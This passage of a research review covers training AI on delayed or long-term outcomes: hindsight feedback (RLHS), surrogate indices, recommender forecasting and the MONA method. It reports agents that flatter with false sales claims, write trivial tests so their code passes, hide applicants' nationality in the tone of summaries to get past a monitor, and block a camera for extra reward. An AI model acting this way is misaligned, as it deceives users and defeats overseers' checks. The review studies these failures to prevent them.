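Training on foresight feedback rewards the false claim, and the reward grows as the claim becomes more convincing. With hindsight feedback, the claim scores −1 no matter how firmly the customer believes it.

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model can still remove the motive to deceive, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. This holds only if the errors are small enough. If the world model wrongly gave the television a 30 per cent chance of having 8K, selling it would score −0.4, and honesty would still score higher. At 60 per cent, selling it would score 0.2, and the false claim would again score higher than honesty. The chatbot no longer gains by making customers more hopeful than a sale requires, but it can gain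 by steering them towards products that the world model overrates.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. In the paper's analysis, stopping after N steps changes the measured difference between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The more a person cares about the distant future, the higher γ is and the longer the simulation must be. Keeping the error within 1 per cent of the largest possible return takes 43 steps when γ is 0.9 and 458 when it is 0.99.

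### What customers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the simulated shop, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
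|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that got almost perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight from the weaker world model was nearly as useful as hindsight from the stronger one.

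The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B in 10 shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight. They rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

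| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that asked for ratings at checkout would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots. The ratings differed a few minutes later, when customers of the ordinary chatbot found out what they had bought.

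The study is strong evidence about simple consequences. The researchers gave participants their requirements, participants spent none of their own money, and a single fact determined whether a purchase was good. Hindsight therefore closed a delay gap of a few minutes, but it could not reveal a reflection gap because nobody had to work out what they really wanted. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may fail where causes interact over many stages, as they would in a student's progress from September to spring.

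The training feedback also came from a simulated judge. To check it, the researchers showed each of 10 scenarios to 30 people, and the judge's choice matched the majority's in all 10. Ten cases are too few to establish close agreement, because a judge that matched the majority in 75 per cent of cases would still match it in all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

The result depends on how much the hindsight reveals. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. It was trained with partial hindsight, which reveals nothing about the products the customer didn't buy. A customer who finds that the racks adjust has no reason to complain, and never learns that the cheaper machine had them too. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals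 the full information, but people rarely have that about the choices they didn't make.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Simulated consequences can also be later turns of the same conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a speech but doesn't say who the audience is. At first, they will probably like a finished draft more than a question about the audience, but the question may lead to a better speech with less rewriting.

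*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a way to give the question credit for this. The developers simulate several ways in which the conversation could continue after a reply, and a scoring function judges each complete conversation against the user's goal. The reply's reward is the average:

reward of a reply = average of R(conversation so far + simulated continuation | goal).

They then train the model to produce replies that lead to better simulated conversations. The simulation needs a model of how users respond, and a function R that can distinguish good conversations from bad ones. If R scores only the finished speech, teaching the user to write the next one doesn't raise a reply's score.

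This kind of reward contains a forecast. Developers can safely use it to compare possible replies at the same point in a conversation, but adding it up over all the turns could bring back the trap described by Marklund and colleagues. RLHS as tested avoids this because the evaluator judges each visit once, after it ends. The next section discusses a further objection, that training on outcomes that depend on many steps gives an agent room to game the reward through plans the overseer doesn't understand.

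### Predicting an outcome that is months away

Some consequences are too slow to wait for and too complicated to simulate. In these cases, economists and medical researchers often use surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for a late outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the late outcome.

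Suppose a company wants to know whether a new algebra tutor raises marks in a spring exam, but has only two weeks of data on the students who use it. It also has complete records of earlier students, including their exam marks. Let S be the early measurements, such as a quiz score and hours of practice. Let X be facts about the student from before the trial, and let Y be the exam mark. The surrogate index is the expected mark given what the company can see early:

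μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The company estimates μ from the earlier students. It then assigns the tutor at random to some of the new students and compares the average index of students who have the tutor with that of students who don't. In an invented linear example, each extra quiz point is associated with 0.6 more exam marks, and each extra hour of practice with 0.5 more. A tutor that adds 5 quiz points and 2 hours of practice then has a predicted effect of 3 + 1 = 4 marks.

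The prediction is correct on average under three conditions. Assignment to the tutor must be random, or as good as random once the company allows for X. The early measurements must predict exam marks in the same way for the new students as for the earlier ones, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The third condition is surrogacy. If W records whether a student has the new tutor, it requires

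W ⊥ Y | S, X,

which means that W and Y are independent once S and X are known. Among students with the same background, quiz score and practice time, those with the tutor must do no better or worse in the exam than those without it. The tutor can then affect exam marks only by changing the early measurements.

Surrogacy often fails. For instance, smaller classes may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure. The company in the example could not detect such a failure from its data, because it has no exam marks for students who used the tutor.

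Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to recover them using data from three other sites. With employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, the method came close to the true long-term effect. For employment, the standard error was also 35 per cent smaller than with the nine-year data, because the index built from those early records leaves out later variation unrelated to the programme.

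### When the agent optimises the early measurements

A trained agent would try to maximise a surrogate index, unlike the California programme's staff. For example, if the company rewards its tutor for the predicted exam mark, the tutor might discover that it can drill students on the exact quiz questions.

| Tutor | Quiz gain | Extra practice | Predicted exam gain | Actual exam gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
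| Teaches algebra | 5 points | 2 hours | 4 marks | 4 marks |
| Drills the quiz questions | 12 points | none | 7.2 marks | 0 |

Training would favour the second tutor. Surrogacy no longer holds, because a drilled student does worse in the exam than another student with the same quiz score. The prediction was accurate for the earlier students because their scores reflected what they had learned, which is no longer true after training.

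Technology companies have run into the same problem. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. One participant described a company that finds a link between how much people use a service after 7 days and how much they use it after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, use at 7 days will rise, but it will no longer predict use at 60 days.

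For ordinary product changes, early results are usually a fair guide to later ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which two-week and two-month results led to the same decision 95 per cent of the time. The exceptions often involve the quality of content. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar material in some users' rankings, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

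The 95 per cent figure is limited evidence about learned agents, because it describes changes that employees designed, often for reasons other than raising one number, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises its reward. Platforms also tend to stop experiments whose early results look bad, so they know less about how harmful changes develop. The workshop's participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. For an agent, that would mean repeatedly checking whether the early measurements still predict the outcome after training has changed the agent's behaviour.

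### Recommenders trained on longer outcomes

A surrogate index can guide decisions as well as evaluate them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used predicted 18-month revenue to learn a rule for targeting customers. After the first month of data, the predicted effect was indistinguishable from the revenue effect the company later observed. A rule learned directly from the first six months' revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

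Spotify uses early signals in a similar way to recommend podcasts. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe a system that ranks shows a user has never heard by

score = chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening in the next 60 days, if they try it.

Suppose 10 per cent of users try one show and then listen on 3 days, while 5 per cent try another and then listen on 10 days. The first scores 0.3 (0.10 × 3) and the second 0.5 (0.05 × 10). Spotify's older system would have ranked the first show higher because it used only the chance of a first try.

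Nobody can observe 60 days of listening to a new show until 60 days have passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore used complete listening records for older shows to train a statistical model that predicts later listening from the first days. The model updates its forecast for a new show each day as more data arrive, and tracks how uncertain the forecast is.

In a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users, Spotify compared this system with one that had the same 60-day objective but waited for complete records. Because both systems had the same objective, the test measures the benefit of predicting long-term listening early. Days of listening per recommendation shown rose by 7 per cent, and minutes by more than 10 per cent. For recently released shows, both rose by more than 50 per cent. Users tried slightly fewer new podcasts overall, so a team that tracked only first tries would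 have counted the change as a small loss. Spotify has since adopted the method.

This recommender has fewer opportunities than a tutor to corrupt its early signals. It can choose which podcasts to show, but it cannot rewrite them to make the first week more gripping, and its forecasts are eventually corrected using complete records. A chatbot writes every word the user reads, and usually nobody records how its advice turned out.

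Zhang and colleagues' system predicts how often people listen, though they present it as a way to improve long-term satisfaction. Sixty days of use can still reflect a habit that people would rather not have, as in the potato-chip example of Kleinberg and colleagues. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) instead trains a short-video recommender on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day test on about 5 per cent of the platform's traffic, both reported satisfaction and watch time rose, but the test was too short to show whether users were glad of the extra viewing a month later.

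### A mode for long-term well-being

For chatbots that give personal advice, the outcomes need to be long-term and closer to what people value. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), the position paper discussed earlier, proposes an optional mode trained and evaluated on such outcomes. These would include less regret, progress towards the user's goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

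To measure these, a company could ask willing users to answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Anderson and colleagues suggest evaluating systems with established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler (a short measure of flourishing), alongside questions about the decision a user faced. The company would train on the answers only after researchers had validated them for that purpose. Questions about the decision seem more promising for judging a single piece of advice, since one conversation about a job offer is unlikely to change someone's overall satisfaction with life.

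Anderson and colleagues concede that such outcomes create a credit-assignment problem: it is hard to tell which of many earlier actions caused a late result. A user may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot in a month while also changing jobs or falling ill. Suppose a new way of responding raises well-being a month later by 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a company would need follow-up answers from about 39,000 people in each of two groups, which would cost far more to collect than the same number of thumbs-up ratings.

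The paper discusses three kinds of training signal that could help, at different costs.

| Signal | How developers would use it | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Features of single replies | Reward a reply that invites the user to consider another person's perspective, or offers support without endorsing a claim | Evidence that these features lead to better outcomes |
| Predicted outcomes | Train a value model to forecast the final outcome from part of a conversation, and reward progress | A prior decision about which outcome counts |
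| Comparisons of whole conversations | Prefer the conversation that ended in less regret or greater clarity | Outcome reports, which take time to collect |

The paper's example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but over several weeks such answers can keep the user from facing the situation. Only a comparison of whole conversations would penalize the chatbot for that.

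The signals that are easier to collect are surrogates, so they have the same weakness as the quiz score. A chatbot rewarded for tolerating ambiguity could learn to sound uncertain even when the facts are plain. When the signal is a predicted outcome, Anderson and colleagues recommend the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, which rewards only changes in the forecast. They add that shaping only helps an agent reach an objective someone has already specified.

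Anderson and colleagues also answer four opposing views. One is that ordinary preference training is the right default, because most users want an agreeable assistant and may resent one that moralises. Their answer is to keep that default and let users choose the other mode. This protects people who only want help with a spreadsheet, but people already drawn in by a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to switch.

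Critics could also object that long-term measurement is too noisy and invades privacy. The paper replies that companies already train on engagement and retention, which affect people's lives without anyone auditing the results, and that follow-ups can be voluntary and brief. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that follow-up answers are accurate enough to train on. People who respond weeks later may differ from those who don't, and a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may report that it helped. The paper's suggestion to evaluate first and train later is a better answer to this objection.

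Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by citing the user's right to choose the mode and override its advice, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. The last objection is that companies could get the same benefits from product design, such as a button for a more critical style, without changing how they train the model. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to keep working against such features. They report no experiment on this, but a company could run one by giving some users a model trained on delayed outcomes and others an ordinary model instructed to act as a coach, then asking both groups months later what they regret.

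## Can the overseer look ahead while the agent optimises only its next step?

An agent that optimises a delayed outcome is rewarded for any plan that produces a good measurement, including plans that nobody understands. A teacher would soon notice a tutor that drills students on quiz questions, but a more capable agent might find tricks that no teacher would recognise. One way to avoid this is to have an overseer (the person, model or procedure that evaluates the agent's actions) judge whether each step will help in the long run, and to reward the agent only for its current step.

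### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed this division of labour in 2014, in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He worried that if machines as smart as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as human ones do. His alternative was a machine that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives each possible action *a* the score V(*a*), which is how highly the operator would rate it after reflecting. The agent picks the action with the highest score.

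Approval-direction resembles indirect normativity, which also specifies a procedure instead of a goal, but it demands less of the overseer. Judging outcomes directly could require an overseer who can evaluate the whole future, whereas an approval-directed agent only needs its overseer to judge its next action. An approval-directed algebra tutor would do whatever an experienced teacher, after some thought, would want it to do next. The tutor doesn't need a goal about the spring, even though the teacher has to think that far ahead.

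### Moving the foresight into the reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), turned this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is getting high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. It is multi-step when the high return requires at least two of the agent's steps together. Flattery in a single answer is a single-step hack, which MONA does not address.

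Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise its expected return up to the end of the episode. When the agent takes action aᵢ in state sᵢ, MONA trains it to maximise only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so this is myopic optimisation with discount factor γ = 0.

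In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 ten steps later, an agent with γ at 0 took the 1. Suppose an overseer who expects the 3 gives an approval of 2 for each step of waiting and 0 for taking the 1. Waiting then scores 2 and taking the reward scores 1, so the agent waits. If the overseer didn't know about the 3 and gave no approval for waiting, the agent would take the 1, even if it could predict the 3 perfectly. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this approach as replacing foresight via optimisation with foresight via reward.

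The overseer's approval includes a forecast, and so did the rewards in the trap that Marklund and colleagues described. A MONA agent avoids that trap because it never adds up forecasts over several steps.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent learns an optimal policy if the approval it receives equals the expected value of the next state under the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onward, the agent earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. At each step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and repeating this at every step cannot reduce the expected reward. MONA can therefore outperform an overseer who finds it easier to recognise good steps than to think of them.

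The main constraint is that approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The overseer may consult a prediction market, spend months researching the likely effects or ask the agent to explain its plan. But if the overseer waits for the result and scores it, the approval brings later rewards back into the objective. In the discussion below the blog post, one of the researchers suggested a small exception: the overseer of an agent that operates a computer could safely see the page that a click opens, which would prevent many silly mistakes.

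### What the agent has an incentive to control

Theorem 3.1 in the paper uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by controlling it. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for a single decision, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a quantity the objective counts.

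Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but those states don't affect the objective for that action. The agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

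The agent thus gains nothing by tampering with its reward system in step 1 to benefit in step 5, unless the overseer approves of the tampering. It still gains by misleading the overseer about the current step. The theorem also applies only to what the training objective rewards, and a trained network may choose its actions by a different criterion.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In each, both agents received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited earlier actions with later rewards.

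In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

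After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough held-out tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

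Rewards for tests had a tenth of the weight of rewards for code. Invented scores illustrate how this weighting affects each agent when it writes its tests.

| Tests | Rater's score | Share the code later passes | Ordinary objective | MONA objective for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.095 + 0.7 = 0.795 | 0.095 |
| Trivial | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.090 + 1.0 = 1.090 | 0.090 |

MONA rewards the thorough tests here only because the rater favours them. Filan (2025), interviewing Lindner for his podcast on AI safety research, objected that trivial tests would score just as well if the rater judged correctness alone. Lindner answered that the model would be unlikely to begin with trivial tests and that nothing in training would push it towards them. He added that the rater probably had a slight bias towards more comprehensive tests, which he considered realistic because a person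 would also find ten identical tests strange. The team never tried a reward for correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well MONA works when the overseer is indifferent between an honest first step and the first step of a hack.

The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A separate model penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time but always matched their nationality, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

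The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh woman with an income just above her expenses had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English woman with identical finances had "very little disposable income". The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

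The monitor failed to detect the hidden signal, but there is little evidence that its penalty taught the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning, and one run suggests that it didn't. In that run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

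The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. Each box earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent can almost double its reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. For approval, the researchers used the value function of a policy that pushes in exactly one box. The MONA agent learned to push in only one box, while agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera.

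The researchers also started MONA training from a neural network that always blocked the camera, and the training removed this behaviour. This is useful evidence because a myopic agent that doesn't start with a hack might avoid the hack only because it never tries it.

### Noisy forecasts and longer horizons

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also varied the quality of the approval and the number of steps the agent optimised over. In the intermediate versions, the agent optimised its rewards over the next several steps plus the approval at the end of them. When the approval was accurate, an agent that optimised over one step did what the designer wanted, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew.

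The researchers then added random noise to the approval. The one-step agent became less reliable at the task, but even with a lot of noise, the agent still performed well without hacking at some longer horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval. Approval let the agent perform the task with a short horizon, which kept it from hacking.

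Imperfect foresight was enough in the language-model experiments too, where the rater ignored coverage and the monitor checked for only one fault. But the researchers could identify a safe horizon in Camera Dropbox because they knew what the hack was. A developer who cannot recognise the hack would have to choose a horizon some other way.

A longer horizon doesn't guarantee more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. For the same reason, a myopic agent could carry out a multi-step hack by chance if the first steps looked attractive on their own. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but the possibility means they can't prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks.

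### Process supervision

MONA differs from process supervision, which rewards each step of an agent's work, such as each line of a calculation, instead of only the final answer. Process supervision specifies what the feedback covers, but not whether training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. If training does pass them back, the agent learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, so it can still prepare a hack.

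The ordinary agents in these experiments had process supervision. A rater scored their tests, and a monitor checked their summaries, yet they still learned to write trivial tests and to signal nationality. A tutor rewarded for each clear explanation and for the later quiz score could similarly learn to clearly explain the exact quiz questions.

### The dispute with hindsight feedback

Under MONA, the overseer may not look at consequences, but Liang and colleagues got more honest shopping advice by showing evaluators simulated consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar approach in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a copy of the decision model that was no longer being trained, and used the reward from that copy's decision as approval for the summary.

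The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, although it still optimised only its first step. The frozen model already reacted to favourable and unfavourable wording, and the agent learned to exploit those reactions even though the model could not learn a code. Myopic optimisation did not prevent this, because the approval for that step already reflected the later result.

The simulator that Liang and colleagues used ignores the chatbot's claims, but the chatbot can still influence which television the customer buys. So in both experiments, the agent's words affect someone else's decision, which determines the reward.

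The two tasks differ in the quality of the reward. In the shop, a purchase scored well if it met the customer's needs, as the designers wanted, so steering a customer towards a suitable television was good service. In the loan task, decisions scored well if they matched nationality, which the designers were trying to prevent, so steering the decision model towards Welsh applicants was a hack. The two findings are therefore compatible, and each method removes an incentive that the other leaves in place.

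| Way to gain reward | With hindsight simulation | With MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Make a poor action sound promising | Little gain, if the simulator is accurate | Still possible |
| Exploit a flaw in how the designers score outcomes | Still possible | No gain from later outcomes, unless the overseer's forecast has the same flaw |
| Prepare a hack that pays off in a later step | Still possible, if the simulation includes that step | No gain, unless the preparation itself wins approval |

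In response to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues classify sycophancy as a single-step hack. They argue that for future superhuman models it will be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people evaluate work they could not judge alone). This is a judgment about future systems, and neither team compared foresight and hindsight on the same task. For a shop assistant whose recommendations are easy to check, the experiments favour hindsight.

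Many real overseers would fall between these two approaches. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects good plans that they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | May overrate an action that looks good |
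| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may foresee that a hack will pay and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent may nudge them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards almost the same plans as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world and scores the result | Is ordinary reinforcement learning |

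The main experiments used predictions of how useful an action would be. The frozen decision model corresponds to an overseer who finishes the task in a simulator. Hindsight simulation roughly corresponds to the same arrangement, with the customer in the overseer's place.

The list also shows why a school could not simply add exam results to a MONA tutor's training. Teachers may use what they learned from earlier pupils to judge the tutor's next step. But if the school kept retraining an automated overseer on the exam results of the tutor's own pupils, the overseer might learn to approve whatever raised marks, including drills on likely questions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude step-by-step rewards that developers derive from outcomes.

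### Costs and objections

Some of the agents in the programming experiment found a single-step hack, writing code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, because one step gives the agent fewer options and less chance to reach situations that people don't understand. That holds only if the steps are small enough. For a tutor, a step could be one hint or a month of lessons, and a teacher can judge the hint far more reliably. A very capable agent might do serious damage even in one short step.

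MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody could have foreseen. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so losing such moves brings no benefit. But when the reward may be faulty, a strategy that nobody understands could be brilliant or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

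Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner using the example of an AI that writes a book. The overseer approves the first paragraph after imagining a finished book that sells well, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. The overseer has then rewarded the first step of a harmful plan, even though training was myopic. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that a bad plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as the honest alternatives, and that training gives the agent no reason to search for such plans. This makes the problem less likely, but an overseer who consistently misses the same flaw could still approve every paragraph.

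A model may also plan ahead even though its training objective does not reward planning. For example, language models that learn only to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might reason about its own goals and take a single step that commits its future self to them. Reinforcement learning would not reward this directly, but it might favour agents that do it. MONA also does nothing to remove long-term goals that a model acquired before training with it.

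Readers of the blog post questioned how useful the method would be in practice. One asked for results on tasks that the researchers had not chosen because they could be hacked. One of the researchers replied that they had tried more realistic settings but could not get ordinary multi-step training to work well there. Another reader asked whether the overseer could do as well by choosing the actions itself. The researcher pointed out that the MONA agents improved during training in both language-model tasks, but conceded that in one of them the "bad programmer" instruction had made the rater stronger than the agent.

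The paper also reports an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate but settled into normal bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

Farquhar and colleagues published their work on MONA in 2025 but did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking before it caused serious harm, and advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare disguised failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them. Training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor may teach it to evade the monitor.

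### An overseer that has to learn

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already behaved perfectly. Real developers would have to learn approval from limited data, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) was a first attempt to test this. Heath, an independent researcher, first checked the original team's released data for agents with neural networks. He then trained two simple classifiers to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, one for each outcome, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

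| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did what the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original team's runs, so they are not an independent replication. The third row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. In about 88 per cent of episodes, the agent neither hacked nor completed the task, and an agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to block a camera first. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. He notes that longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

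## Can the objective be given to a planner, a hierarchy of goals or a reasoning model?

Most of the methods described so far use reward to convey people's aims to the agent. Training adjusts the agent until it earns a high reward, and the agent then acts without consulting the objective. Developers can instead give the agent a stated objective to consult at each choice. A tutor built this way would predict the result of each possible lesson, compare the predictions with a description of what the student wants to achieve by spring, and give the lesson whose predicted result is closest to that description.

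Developers could then directly read the criterion the agent uses to choose, which would narrow the adoption gap. But the agent would still need a description of the intended outcome, a forecast of what leads to it, and a way to connect the two. At least one of these usually has to be learned from data, and that part can have the same problems as a learned reward.

### An agent that searches for the lowest cost

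Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out a well-known design of this kind in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In a passage quoted in Wollowski's 2024 summary of the paper, he says he wants machines driven by intrinsic objectives instead of external rewards. A preview of the design, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), describes six modules. Four of them produce the choice:

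- The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort.
- The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost and outputs its first action.

The other two are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the rest to the task. After each action, the agent observes the result and plans again, a procedure engineers call model-predictive control.

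The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of a built-in rule. The critic is a trained network that predicts later intrinsic costs. In simplified form, a planner that looks T steps ahead minimises

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T) + critic(s_T),

where C is the intrinsic cost and s₁ to s_T are the predicted states. Apart from the sign, C plays the part of reward and the critic plays the part of value. The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is that the agent applies them to predicted consequences before it acts. If a school changed C from "unfinished homework" to "problems the student cannot solve alone", the planner could choose differently in the next lesson, although the school would have to retrain the critic.

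The critic matters most for distant goals. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 ten steps later, a planner that looks eleven steps ahead finds the 3 and waits. A planner that looks only five steps ahead does not reach the 3, so it depends on the critic to predict it. A critic trained only on five-step episodes cannot make that prediction, so the delay gap returns even though the developers stated the objective correctly. Meta AI lists how to train the critic as an open question in LeCun's proposal.

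LeCun proposes to handle long horizons by planning at several levels of detail. A model of a cook's hand movements is accurate only for a moment, but a coarser model can predict that someone making crêpes will mix the batter, ladle it into the pan and flip the crêpe. He proposes to learn such models with a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which can leave out unpredictable details because it predicts a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. The upper planner chooses a sequence of abstract actions that minimises the overall cost function. These actions set conditions, such as properly mixed batter, and the lower planner searches for movements that meet them.

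### What the planners built by 2026 can do

By October 2026, researchers had built parts of this design, mainly for robots and simulated environments. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and three academic institutions, describes a two-level planner called HWM. The user supplies a picture of the desired result. An encoder turns the current view and the goal picture into lists of numbers, z₁ and z_g. The upper planner then searches for a sequence of large actions l₁ to l_H that minimises

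‖z_g − F(l₁, …, l_H; z₁)‖,

the distance between the goal and the final state that the world model F predicts. The first predicted state along this path becomes the lower planner's goal. Both levels plan again as new observations arrive.

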